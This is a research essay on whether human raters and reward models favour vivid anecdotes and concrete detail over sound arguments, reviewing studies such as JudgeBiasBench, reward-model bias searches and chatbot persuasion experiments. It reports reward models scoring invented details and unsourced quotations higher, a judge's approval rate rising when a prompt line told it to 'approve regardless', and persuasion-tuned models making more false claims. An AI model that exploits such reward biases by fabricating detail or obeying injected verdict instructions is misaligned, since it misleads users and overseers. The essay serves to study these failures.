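A credit score of 672 is below 680 whatever the applicant has been through, but there is no such threshold for how many cities it takes to show that lower speed limits save lives. A grader of arguments has to decide that without a rule. Chun and Elkins warn against extending their result to open-ended tasks, and some of their side experiments show why. They tried three cases with no clear answer, and in the one about whether a student had made "substantial progress", the emotional story raised approval by 8.2 points. The interval runs from −1.5 to +17.9, so the result is compatible with no effect or with one as large as the smaller human effects.

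In another variant, Chun and Elkins removed the rules against considering personal narratives and put the story among the facts of the case. This is closer to a chatbot's answer, where illustration and evidence appear in the same paragraphs. Approval rose by 2.4 points. They call this negligible because it is below their preset limit of 3 points, but the interval extends to 5.8.

The sympathy result in *Judge AI* is also less stable than the main experiment suggests. The case file was too long for GPT-4o, so Posner and Saran gave it summaries of the precedent and the trial judgment. They think the summaries may have removed subtle cues about the defendant. They then ran four newer models on the full documents at two settings each. Four of those eight runs showed a sympathy effect, and in one of the four the effect was in the opposite direction to the judges'.

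They also asked GPT-4o to act as a legal scholar and assess whether the trial court had decided correctly. This is much closer to what a reward model does, because it involves grading someone else's reasoning. A sympathy effect appeared here (p = 0.012), though according to the paper's description GPT-4o agreed more often with the conviction when the defendant was sympathetic. An irrelevant feature of the case therefore affected the grade, though not in the way it affected the judges.

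Other studies have found that stories do influence models. Raiyan's *Narrative over Numbers* (2026) reports that language models show the identifiable victim effect and that alignment training, the stage that includes training on preferences, can amplify it. *Bad company corrupts good morals* (2026) found that emotional narratives made models less accurate on moral questions. The effect was largest when the narrative closely matched the question, as illustrations in chatbot answers nearly always do.

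The models in these experiments also differ from a trained reward model. They were general models given a prompt that explained the task and usually the rules. A scoring reward model gets no such explanation and learns what counts as good from the raters' choices. If those choices favor stories, its scores will too, even if the language model it started from could apply a lending rule firmly. Posner and Saran write that their conclusion wouldn't apply to models that developers have fine-tuned or trained on human feedback. GPT-4o had already had such training, so they presumably mean further training for judging, which is what a reward model gets.

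The experiments are better evidence about LLM judges, because a developer can write a rule into the prompt, such as "give no credit for a general conclusion drawn from one case". The judge must still recognize when an argument breaks the rule, which is harder than comparing 672 with 680. A model may also follow a bad rule. When Chun and Elkins inserted a line telling the models to approve regardless, the approval rate rose from 34% to 85%.

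### Missing a flaw and liking a story

The third reply concerns what a wrong verdict proves. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, introduce a benchmark called JudgeBiasBench and object that earlier work had mixed up two kinds of failure. In their notation, simplified here, a judge's verdict depends on three things:

verdict = f(Q, Z, C)

A good judge would consider only how well the answers do the task. A judgment bias is a systematic change in the verdict when the quality of the answers stays the same but their context changes, or features that don't matter to the task change, such as tone or length. A judgment error is a wrong estimate of quality that comes from limited knowledge or reasoning ability.

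Zhou and colleagues give the example of a judge that prefers an answer giving the square root of 36 as 7, on the grounds that 7 times 7 is 36. Earlier researchers had labeled such cases "fallacy-oversight bias". Zhou and colleagues argue that the judge failed to check the multiplication rather than preferring fallacies. Their benchmark therefore measures bias only on pairs that the judge ranked correctly before the irrelevant feature was added. It covers twelve biases, including concreteness.

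A reward model may prefer a vivid, faulty answer because it missed the fault or because it is biased toward vividness. A model that misses faults needs more ability, more time or tools for checking. A biased model needs training on pairs of answers that differ in vividness but not in quality, so that it learns to ignore vividness. If most of these preferences come from missed faults, reward models should improve as their underlying models do, and the charge that they favor illustration is inaccurate.

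But vividness may be the reason the judge misses the flaw. When Chen and colleagues added imagery to fallacious arguments without changing the reasoning, readers became slightly worse at spotting the fallacy. By the definition above, this is a bias because only Z changed. It is also an error because it is a wrong estimate of Q, yet Zhou and colleagues write that errors have nothing to do with Z. Their distinction has no clear place for a feature that affects the verdict by hiding the flaw.

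The difference still matters in practice, as a small calculation shows. Suppose one reward model has a taste for vividness and adds 0.3 points for it. Another has no such taste, but takes off 0.8 points for a flaw in plain prose and only 0.5 for the same flaw in vivid prose, where it is harder to see. The Bradley-Terry formula gives these results for two counterfactual pairs:

| Reward model | Vivid sound beats plain sound | Vivid faulty beats plain faulty |
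|---|---|---|
| Taste for vividness | 57% | 57% |
| Flaws hidden by vividness | 50% | 57% |

A test that uses only faulty answers can't show whether a reward model prefers vivid prose, like the first model, or is worse at finding flaws in it, like the second. Subtracting 0.3 points from every vivid answer would correct the first model. In the second, it would remove the gap between the two faulty answers, but the vivid sound answer would then lose to the plain sound one 57% of the time. Making the second model as good at finding flaws in vivid prose as in plain prose would correct it, but the same improvement would not change the first model's preference for vivid prose.

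The distinction is less reassuring when a reward model is trained on the ratings, because the raters' errors can become a bias in the reward model. Suppose the raters behave like the second model, with no preference for vividness itself, and the reward model can't detect the flaws at all. If half of the pairs are sound and half are faulty, the raters pick the vivid version about 54% of the time overall. The reward model can't learn that this happens only with faulty answers, so the best fit is a bonus of about 0.15 points for every vivid answer.

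Noticing a flaw in an argument may not stop it from influencing a rater. *Learning From False Stories* (Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann, 2026) reports online experiments in which people were paid for accuracy. False numbers hardly changed their beliefs, but false stories left a substantial effect. The paper presents this as an example of how false information can shape beliefs even after a retraction or correction. If raters respond the same way, giving them more time to find flaws would solve only part of the problem.

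### Four questions of fact

Both sides can accept that examples often help, raters miss flaws, and optimization magnifies whatever the reward favors. They disagree on four questions that evidence could settle.

1. Do people choose an anecdote over a better argument when they have to pick one? The charge requires that they do so often enough to outweigh their preference for good reasons. If they mainly like examples that come with reasons, training on their choices will teach models to give both.
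2. Do reward models give a higher score to the more illustrated or more concrete answer even when it is the worse one? A preference between two equally good answers is harmless by comparison.
3. Can automated judges tell a cogent argument from a weak one when no stated rule settles the matter? If they can, developers could use them to correct the raters' mistakes. If they can't, a reward model has little to go on except features that are easier to detect.
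4. Can developers reward reasoning separately from surface features? Subtracting a bonus for vividness may be enough if the problem is taste, but if vivid writing hides flaws, the reward has to depend on an assessment of the reasoning itself.

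## Whether people prefer anecdotes to arguments

People don't reliably prefer anecdotes to arguments. In psychology experiments, stories and statistics change opinions about equally well on average, and which works better depends on what the experimenters measure and how much the audience has at stake. In political conversations with chatbots, large numbers of factual claims change more minds than storytelling does. But most of this research measures what people believe after reading something, whereas raters of chatbot answers judge the writing itself. Some evidence suggests that people give vivid and personal writing more credit when they judge it than when they decide what to believe.

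### The elusive vividness effect

In 1980 the psychologists Nisbett and Ross argued that vivid information influences people more than dry information does. They called information vivid if it was emotionally interesting, easy to picture and close to the audience in time or place. Two years later Taylor and Thompson reviewed the laboratory experiments and called the effect "weak if existent at all". *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) describes a later pair of experiments in which vividness made people rate a message as more persuasive but didn't change their attitudes. This may explain why people believe in the effect despite the weak evidence.

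Blondé and Girandola then pooled 43 experiments with 7,575 participants, most of them students, and did find an effect. Vivid messages moved attitudes 0.31 standard deviations further than plain ones (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.43) and intentions to act 0.39 further (0.23 to 0.56). If attitudes follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the vivid version would be more favorable than a randomly chosen reader of the plain version about 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

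The true effect is probably smaller. When Blondé and Girandola dropped the most extreme results, the two figures fell to 0.17 and 0.22. They also had to leave out experiments that reported no significant effect without giving the numbers, which pushes the average up. They doubt that journals' preference for positive results distorted their data, but their tests for such a distortion were close to significant (p = 0.07 for attitudes and 0.09 for intentions).

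The experiments also made messages vivid in a dozen ways, including photographs, sound effects and concrete wording, and all but three experiments concerned products or health. Adding a photograph to an advertisement tests whether people respond to the livelier of two equally good cases, not whether they would accept a story in place of better evidence. Only three of the 43 experiments compared a narrative or an anecdote with statistics, and their effects were −0.08, 0.12 and 2.22, too far apart for an average to mean much.

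### Stories against statistics

*A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Effectiveness of Narrative vs. Statistical Evidence* (Xu, 2023) pooled 65 more such comparisons from outside the literature on vividness, with 13,113 participants. Narratives and statistics were almost equally persuasive overall. The average correlation between the type of evidence and how well it persuaded was 0.016, with a confidence interval from −0.014 to 0.045. Narratives were more persuasive in health messages that urged people to take preventive measures.

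A tie on average can conceal opposite results, for example on opinions and intentions. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2015), a meta-analysis prompted by health campaigns, found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while narratives had more influence on what people intended to do. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025) found a similar pattern for environmental messages. Narratives made risks seem greater and strengthened intentions to act. Statistics affected attitudes only under some conditions, and had more effect when the numbers were local.

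*When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) pooled 61 papers and found that anecdotes had more influence than statistics when people were emotionally engaged. Statistics had more influence when the threat was mild, or when the issue was unrelated to health or affected someone else. So the story of the boy outside the bakery might well persuade a parent in Millbrook to drive more slowly, while the accident figures would be more likely to persuade a reader in another country who wonders whether lower limits work.

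Even the form of the question can change the result. Betsch, Haase and colleagues (2015) found in *The narrative bias revisited* that reading about single cases can distort people's judgments of a risk although they also see its base rate, or overall frequency. The distortion was largest when people judged the risk without using numbers, and those judgments also best predicted what they intended to do. An experimenter who asks for a percentage may therefore find a weaker preference for stories than one who asks how risky something feels.

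### Weak arguments with strong images

None of these averages covers the decisive comparison, a vivid weak argument against a plain strong one. *Vividness Can Undermine or Enhance Message Processing* (Smith and Shaffer, 2000) comes closest, with an experiment that varied the imagery and the arguments separately. In it, 288 students had one minute to read a message arguing that airlines shouldn't publicize every terrorist threat. Some read strong arguments, and others read weak ones, such as the claim that frightened passengers might be sick on the carpet.

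The message was worded plainly, with images that supported its conclusion (a spotty prankster making the calls), or with images that undermined it ("foaming martyrs"). A reader who pictures a foaming martyr probably wants the airline to warn them. The table shows the students' average agreement with the message on a scale from 1 to 9.

| Imagery | Weak arguments | Strong arguments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
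| None | 3.67 | 5.75 | 2.08 |
| Fits the conclusion | 3.90 | 6.49 | 2.59 |
| Works against the conclusion | 4.08 | 5.27 | 1.19 |

Images that worked against the conclusion made students less sensitive to the quality of the arguments, and images that fit the conclusion made them more sensitive. Across all the students, only the difference between the two kinds of imagery was statistically significant. The effect came from students who scored low on a questionnaire about how much they enjoy thinking. Argument strength made no significant difference to these students when the images worked against the conclusion. Students who enjoy thinking told strong arguments from weak ones regardless of the imagery.

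Readers agreed much more with the plain strong message than with either of the vivid weak ones. If we again assume bell curves, a random reader of the plain strong message would agree more than a random reader of a vivid weak one 74% or 79% of the time, depending on the imagery. This is good evidence that vividness doesn't generally outweigh reasoning, even when readers have only a minute.

The plain argument's lead would probably shrink if the flaw were subtler. Anyone can see that a soiled carpet is a poor reason to keep quiet about a bomb threat, but a faulty generalization like the one about Millbrook is easier to miss. Each student also read only one message. People who see two side by side may notice a weakness they would otherwise miss, or they may just notice that one is more fun to read.

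### Upvotes and changed minds

Arguments on the Reddit forum Change My View are useful evidence because people write them to convince someone, not for an experiment. *The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild* covers 5.8 million replies from the forum, of which about 1.35% were marked as having changed someone's view. Each reply also has a score, which rises with upvotes and falls with downvotes. The study also includes scores from LessWrong. The average score was 2.84 on Reddit and 3.53 on LessWrong. The table compares four of the study's six patterns of argument with the average reply.

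| Pattern | Chance of changing a view | Reddit score | LessWrong score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causation and examples | +23.0% | +0.19 | +0.09 |
| Personal and anecdotal | +19.7% | +0.29 | +0.54 |
| Induction and probability | +15.4% | −0.01 | −0.37 |
| Deduction and certainty | −20.2% | −0.24 | −0.17 |

The study describes personal and anecdotal replies as strongly preferred "in every context", meaning that they scored above average on all nine Reddit topics and all five LessWrong topics, including physics and AI. On three of the Reddit topics (morality, jobs and education), however, replies built on causes and examples scored higher.

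Replies that gave causes and examples changed views only slightly more often than replies that drew on personal experience, at about 17 in a thousand against 16, although the paper's abstract ranks personal experience first. Causes and examples also did better on seven of the nine topics. The users who most consistently changed others' views wrote in an impersonal, concrete style and succeeded 32% more often than average.

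A changed view means that someone dropped or revised an opinion, whereas an upvote takes a second and can come from any bystander, including one who simply enjoyed the reply or already agreed with it. Prior agreement is a more likely explanation here because the study's software sorted replies by their vocabulary. The personal pattern includes phrases such as "seemed like" and "definitely agree", which can appear in a reply that tells no story. Still, a bystander who votes on an answer to someone else's question is doing nearly the same thing as a rater of chatbot answers. These bystanders gave no extra upvotes for reasoning about probabilities, although it changed more minds than the average reply did.

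### Facts in bulk

The largest experiments on persuasion strategies have used chatbots as the persuaders. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 76,977 UK adults between December 2024 and May 2025. Most of them talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after.

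The researchers gave each model one of eight instructions at random. The basic instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible. The storytelling instruction was to share personal experiences and build a compelling narrative, and the information instruction was to present plenty of facts and evidence. Others were to appeal to the person's moral values or draw out their views before arguing.

Information worked best, moving opinions by 10.60 points, 27% more than the basic instruction. The second-best approach beat the basic instruction by 1.37 points, compared with 2.29 for information, so storytelling was at least 0.9 points behind information. Moral appeals and drawing people out did worse than the basic instruction. A chatbot is an odd teller of personal stories, since it has had no experiences, and participants knew they might be talking to one. But language models in training are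 in the same position.

Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Instructions that produced more claims were more persuasive, by about 0.30 points per extra claim. Across all conditions, the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion. As the number of claims rose, so did the share that were false. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o followed the information instruction, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. Under the other instructions it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate.

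The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one Llama model to use invented information, it made more false claims but didn't become more persuasive. The errors seem to be a by-product of producing many facts.

One part of the study closely resembles preference training. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the other person's mind. At each turn, two Llama models wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked one to send. This made the models 2.32 points more persuasive, but it also added 1.15 claims per conversation and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. Training the same models to imitate persuasive conversations raised accuracy by 4.89 points and had no significant effect on persuasion. For commercial models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, selection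 by the reward model added only 0.63 points of persuasion on average, perhaps because their replies varied less.

These results show that rewarding a model for changing minds can make it somewhat less accurate, even when nobody rewards falsehood. They are weaker evidence that the reward model worked by choosing replies with more facts. At 0.30 points per claim, 1.15 extra claims would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32-point gain, or 15%. That rate comes from comparing instructions and may not apply exactly here, but most of the gain must have come from something else, possibly better reasons, better stories or a friendlier tone.

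### Why expert debaters lost

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with professional persuaders and competitive debaters. The participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. The AI models, all following the information instruction, still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. After 43 of the debaters had practiced against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, they were 4.1 points behind.

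The researchers then restricted the AI to the debaters' message length and typing speed. Its average message shrank from 294 words to 55, and its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims, which this paper calls claim density, accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasion, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. People could hardly tell true claims from false ones. The share of a partner's claims that were false correlated at just 0.05 with the feeling that the partner had lied or made things up.

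In 71% of their conversations, the human persuaders reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of storytelling, because it groups stories with other techniques and depends on the persuaders' own accounts. The restriction on the AI doesn't isolate the effect of claims either, since a shorter message has less room for reasons as well as facts. But when Hackenburg and colleagues entered claims and words into the same model, claims were more strongly associated with persuasion.

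The researchers can't tell why the number of claims matters, but they offer three possible explanations. Each claim may add a little support. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. Or people may treat the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. Only the last would be a clear failure of judgment, because the person would be counting reasons instead of weighing them. All three explanations would predict what happened when the AI had to write short messages. People's ratings of the strength of its arguments fell by about 12 points out of 100, nearly twice as much as their enjoyment of the conversation.

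Fact-checkable claims are one kind of concrete detail, and they can appear in good arguments, bad arguments and stories. An answer about speed limits could name nine cities, the year each one changed its limit and the price of the new signs, yet give hardly any reason to think that lower limits save lives. The Millbrook story also contains checkable claims about a death, a new limit and a year without another death. So these experiments count against the idea that people are especially susceptible to stories, but they don't show that people prefer sound arguments. They suggest that people are swayed by large numbers of specific claims, whether or not those claims are true or support the conclusion. The made-up statistics that persuaded one of the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment would fit this pattern.

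The advantage of facts may also be limited to opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which conversations dense with information were less effective at getting people to take political action, which is similar to the finding that narratives do more to change intentions. In their own fundraising experiment, an AI that gave people facts about what a donation achieves raised far more for Save the Children than professional canvassers did, but they did not compare it with an AI that told stories about the children.

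### What raters reward

People in persuasion experiments report what they think about an issue, whereas raters judge which of two answers is better, often on an issue that means nothing to them. The findings of Freling and colleagues imply that this should favor statistics, because raters have little emotional stake and the question affects someone else. Raters also decide within a minute or so, which leaves little time for stories to benefit from being easy to remember. That could matter, since Blondé and Girandola found larger effects of vividness in experiments where people recalled more of the message.

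However, judging a text seems to make people favor vividness. In the two experiments that Blondé and Girandola describe, vividness improved people's opinion of the message but did not change their attitudes. On Change My View, personal replies ranked first in upvotes but second in changed views. This evidence is weak, but it concerns the kind of judgment that preference data record. If it is right, experiments that measure attitudes underestimate how much raters reward illustration.

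Studies of real ratings give a rough idea of what else influences people's preferences. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) used GPT-4o to infer the reasons for 18,319 choices that visitors had made on Chatbot Arena. It inferred two reasons for most choices.

| Inferred reason | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| Clarity | 48% |
| Thoroughness | 39% |
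| Accuracy | 29% |
| Conciseness | 15% |
| Relevance | 15% |
| Engagement | 11% |
| Innovation | 5% |

Of these seven reasons, engagement is the closest to a taste for illustration, and it was most common in requests for creative writing, where it does no harm. Sound reasoning isn't one of the seven, and thoroughness, which includes detail, has more to do with how much information an answer contains than with how sound its reasoning is. This is partly because of what visitors asked about. More than a third of the questions were about engineering, technology or computing, and fewer than 5% were about the social sciences, so visitors seldom had to choose between a story and an argument on a disputed issue.

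These reasons are guesses, however, because GPT-4o had no access to the visitors' thoughts, and a model that has to explain a choice will probably produce a respectable reason for it. Vodrahalli and colleagues checked the guesses with 50 people, who picked GPT-4o's reason from a list more than 70% of the time. But they were explaining other people's choices, so their agreement shows only that the reasons are plausible.

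A short list of reasons is also likely to leave a lot out. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) describes a method that finds the main dimensions along which options differ and names each one. For movies, wines and moral dilemmas, the named dimensions captured roughly 14% to 17% of the variation between options. For chatbot answers, 15 named dimensions captured 6%. Such a list therefore omits most of what distinguishes one answer from another, and raters may be responding to some of what it omits.

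Experimenters can avoid this problem by deliberately varying one feature. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied the assertiveness of answers from models that are now old, and found that people preferred the more assertive answers. Assertiveness also affected how well people identified errors, and people gave factual mistakes and inconsistencies too little weight when scoring their overall preference. The paper also gives preliminary evidence that training on such scores makes models more assertive.

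Assertiveness and vivid illustration are different qualities, but an answer can easily have both. "Lower limits stop traffic deaths" is more assertive than saying that a single quiet year might be luck. A rater who likes assertive answers could therefore choose the vivid, faulty answer about Millbrook over a sound one full of caveats, even if the candle in the bakery window had no effect on the choice.

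## Whether reward models prefer concrete detail when the answer is worse

Some reward models score a worse answer above a better one because it contains more specific detail, but how often varies greatly between models. When researchers added numbers and technical terms to the worse of two answers and removed them from the better one, one public reward model reversed 38% of its correct rankings and another reversed 8%. Other experiments have found reward models favoring invented facts and broad, shallow answers. None of this directly shows how reward models score anecdotes.

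### Changing one feature at a time

Two answers usually differ in several ways, any of which may explain why one scored higher. To separate the causes, researchers make counterfactual pairs by having a language model rewrite an answer to add or remove one feature.

Guessing the cause without such a test is unreliable. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models compare two answers and name the features that had earned one of them a higher score. They tested each guess by adding the feature to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and by removing it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower its score. GPT-4o's guesses about three reward models passed both tests only 35% to 38% of the time. Models trained on the test results did better, but still passed less than half the time. Some failures may come from clumsy rewriting of the answers,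 but the result is still a reason to distrust plausible explanations of a preference, including those GPT-4o gave for Chatbot Arena visitors' choices.

Rewriting also has problems, because an edit can change more than intended. Suppose a language model has to make the plain, sound answer about speed limits less concrete, and it changes the stopping distances of forty and seventy-five feet to "a short distance" and "a much longer one". The answer now gives less evidence too, since the reader no longer knows how big the difference is. If its score falls, the reward model may be responding correctly to a weaker argument. Similarly, adding true and relevant figures to a poor answer improves it.

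Zhou and colleagues describe an edit that went wrong in this way. A language model had to make the worse of two replies to the message "I want to argue with you" look more attractive. It produced a well-organized guide to arguing productively, which was more useful than the originally better reply, so Zhou and colleagues discarded the pair.

A rewriting model may also tidy up the grammar, which could raise the score regardless of the feature under study. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, guard against this by rewriting twice. GPT-4o first adds the feature to an answer, then removes it from the result. They compare the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, so that both have had the same tidying.

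### Adding detail to the worse answer

Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "concreteness bias" in *OffsetBias*. They collected cases in which language models had picked the wrong answer, guessed what had misled the models, and tested each guess on further examples. Concreteness bias was one of six biases that held up in these tests. They defined it as giving more credibility to answers with specific details, including numbers, complex terminology and citations of authorities.

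The test used only 14 pairs. Two of the four existing reward models tested ranked all 14 correctly, and the other two got 10 and 8 right. Even the perfect scores prove little, because a model that misranks one pair in ten has a 23% chance of getting all 14 right.

Zhou and colleagues made the 362 concreteness pairs in their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, in four steps. The benchmark puts cited authorities in a separate category.

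1. They drew 500 pairs from HelpSteer3-Preference, a large collection in which people had marked the better of two answers. They left out pairs in which the worse answer was more than twice as long as the better one.
2. Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote both answers. It added specific details to the worse one and removed them from the better one, and it had to leave everything else alone as far as possible.
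3. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, compared the rewritten answers. Zhou and colleagues kept a pair only if this model still preferred the answer that people had preferred, which removed 138 of the 500.
4. Two doctoral students checked a sample. In all 12 of the concreteness pairs they looked at, the worse answer had gained the detail and was still worse.

One of the paper's examples is the question of whether 0.9 or 0.11 is greater. The better answer is 0.9. The worse answer is more precise but wrong, with the numbers written as 0.110 and 0.90 and 0.110 given as greater by 0.20.

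Each model judges the pairs before and after the rewriting. Its result is the share of its initially correct verdicts that become wrong. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Type | Correct before the edits | Of those, wrong afterward | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 290 | 23 | 7.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Reward model | 297 | 56 | 18.9% |
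| Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2 | Reward model | 275 | 105 | 38.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | General model used as a judge | 287 | 5 | 1.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | General model used as a judge | 240 | 109 | 45.5% |
| Auto-J-13B | Model trained to judge | 233 | 175 | 75.1% |

The three reward models are the same size, and all started from versions of Llama 3.1. They were about equally accurate before the edits, so an ordinary test would not have revealed how differently they respond to detail. The gap between the best and the worst is too large to be due to chance, with 95% confidence intervals of roughly 5% to 12% and 33% to 44%. The other four reward models in the study fell between 7.8% and 26.8%.

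Training a language model specifically to judge didn't stop it from reversing correct verdicts. Auto-J reversed three quarters of its correct verdicts, and the other three trained judges reversed between 26% and 69%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general model that is now old, reversed almost none. Zhou and colleagues think large general models do well because they know more, which helps when the added details look informative but are misleading. If they are right, some of the difference between models comes from how well they spot false details, not how much they favor detail itself.

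Any rewriting shifts scores a little and can reverse a close verdict, so some reversals have nothing to do with detail. If all reversals happened this way, mistakes would be corrected about as often as correct verdicts were spoiled. Zhou and colleagues report both kinds of change, though only for nine types of edit taken together, including length and emotional tone. For the Skywork model in the first row, the edits spoiled 288 of 3,004 verdicts and corrected 243, almost half of its mistakes, even though they were designed to mislead it. Its accuracy fell only from 83.0% to 81.5%. For Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2, the edits spoiled 639 verdicts and corrected 182, and accuracy fell from 79.3% to 64.0%. The better answer's average lead over the worse one shrank by 7% for the Skywork model and by 45% for the Llama model. So the Llama model has a substantial bias toward surface features, while much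 of the Skywork model's 7.9% may be noise.

The third step of the construction also affects these figures, because it kept only pairs on which a strong model agreed with people after the edits. Such pairs are probably easier than average, which may explain many of the corrected mistakes. This step also removed any pair in which the added detail had fooled Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the most deceptive pairs may be missing and the true rate of reversal could be higher. On the other hand, the edits added detail to one answer and removed it from the other, whereas two answers from a real policy will usually both contain some.

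The benchmark tests numbers and terminology, not anecdotes, so a reward model that reversed 38% of its verdicts on it might still not favor vivid details such as a candle in a bakery window.

### Invented quotations and details

In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) used language models to search for biases, whereas Zhou and colleagues chose in advance which ones to test. Wang and colleagues examined the same Skywork model, which led the RewardBench 2 ranking of reward models at the time.

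The researchers wrote 20 topics, such as questions about plausible but made-up events, and generated user prompts for each. Six language models, most of them small, answered the prompts, and the reward model scored the answers. Another language model proposed features that seemed more common in the high-scoring answers. To test each feature, a rewriting model added it to existing answers, and both the reward model and Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared the versions with and without it. The search kept features that raised the reward even though Claude rated the answers worse with them, and a language model suggested variations on those features for the next round. The features left at the end had to pass a check on new prompts with three different rewriting models.

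The search produced 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics, and a final test on unseen prompts confirmed 10 of them. One of the 17 was a brief, unsourced quotation from a named official or agency. In one example, a user asks whether an update to the video game Elden Ring secretly let PlayStation and PC owners play together. The original answer is only that the model can't verify this. The rewritten answer adds that the game's developer, FromSoftware, stated "No crossplay changes." Other candidates included cognitive psychology terms in answers about whether the model is conscious, and short definitions in parentheses that add almost no information, such as "software algorithm" after "computer program".

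Wang and colleagues suspected that the effect of the quotation was part of a broader bias, so they tested invented details. The rewriting model had to add specific, subtly false details about the fictitious event without changing the answer's length, style or tone, or whether the answer refused the request. The invented details raised the reward by an average of 2.52 ± 0.51 points, but Claude preferred the versions with them only 15.6% of the time.

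By the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 2.52 corresponds to a predicted 93% chance that raters choose the invented details. But in JudgeBiasBench, before the edits, the same reward model scored the better answer 9.15 points higher on average. The prompts were different, so the comparison is rough, but invented details seem to add a little over a quarter as much to the score as a typical difference in quality. That would explain how the model can favor fabrication and still withstand most of the edits by Zhou and colleagues. Fabrication would decide the outcome mainly between answers of similar quality, and a policy that writes 16 answers to one prompt will often produce several that are similar in quality.

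The reward model may fail to detect that the event never happened. It has 8 billion parameters and can't look anything up, and if the event were real, an answer with specific details would usually be better. The high score would then reflect this failure more than a preference for detail, though the policy is rewarded for inventing things in either case.

Unsourced quotations from officials appeared in 1.6% of the original answers on this topic. At that rate, a developer who draws 16 answers will get at least one containing such a quotation 23% of the time, which is often enough for training to reinforce the behavior.

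The search also found that the reward model gave higher scores to answers about politics when they had three spaces between all the words. Raters are very unlikely to have taught it that, so a reward model may acquire preferences its raters never had, possibly including one for vivid illustration. The model favored lists in answers to how-to questions but not across a broad mixture of prompts, so a preference for anecdotes could vary with the subject too.

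Claude did all the judging in place of humans, although the paper's example pairs leave little room for disagreement. All the results come from a single reward model, and the reward models behind the leading commercial chatbots aren't public.

### Why vague answers can win too

Bharadwaj and colleagues made 100 counterfactual pairs of answers for each of five features: length, list structure, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. Three people compared the answers in each pair, and the majority decided. Four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same public preference data, scored the same pairs.

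In the paper, reward models on average favored the version with the exaggerated feature in more than 60% of pairs and differed from the human majority in about 40%. These averages combine very different results. The models chose the list in 89.5% of pairs, and people chose it about as often. The models chose the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, whereas people chose it in 33.7%, or 30 of the 89 pairs with a clear majority.

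Jargon is the closest of the five to concreteness, because both include technical terms. The reward models had almost no preference, choosing the answer with more jargon 47.5% of the time. People tended to reject that answer, choosing it 20.9% of the time.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated the correlation between each feature and the verdicts, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Averaged over the five features, it was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. People slightly disliked these features when little else differed, and the reward model moderately favored them. The average includes lists and flattery, so it doesn't measure how much reward models favor detail.

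Such a difference may come from the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the answer pairs used to train the reward models. When only one answer contained jargon, raters had preferred that answer 54.4% of the time. Yet people disliked jargon in the counterfactual pairs, where it was nearly the only difference. A likely explanation is that knowledgeable writers use more technical terms and are also more often right. Raters who choose the right answer then choose the one with jargon slightly more often than not, and a reward model can learn to give credit for the jargon itself. The same could happen with numbers, names and examples, even if no rater likes them.

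The result on vagueness seems to contradict the evidence that reward models favor detail. They chose the vaguer answer about 61% of the time and disagreed with people in more than half of the pairs. (The people here were three of the paper's authors, because the questions were about research on language technology.)

The rewriting instructions explain most of the contradiction. For the vague version, GPT-4o had to cover many aspects without saying much about any of them. For the specific version, it had to pick the aspect most relevant to the question and discuss it in more depth, at about the same length. The comparison was therefore between many shallow points and a few developed ones. In an example about exercise, the vague answer is that it helps with weight, supports health and enhances well-being, while the specific answer is that it reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and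 the risk of diabetes.

A reward model that gives credit for each separate item in an answer would score both the broad answer about exercise and the answers with added numbers in JudgeBiasBench higher. People in the political persuasion experiments responded similarly to conversations that contained more claims. But neither Bharadwaj and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues varied the number of points and their specificity separately, so this explanation remains a guess. List structure may also have contributed, since one vague answer printed in the paper covers eight labeled topics and the reward models strongly favored lists.

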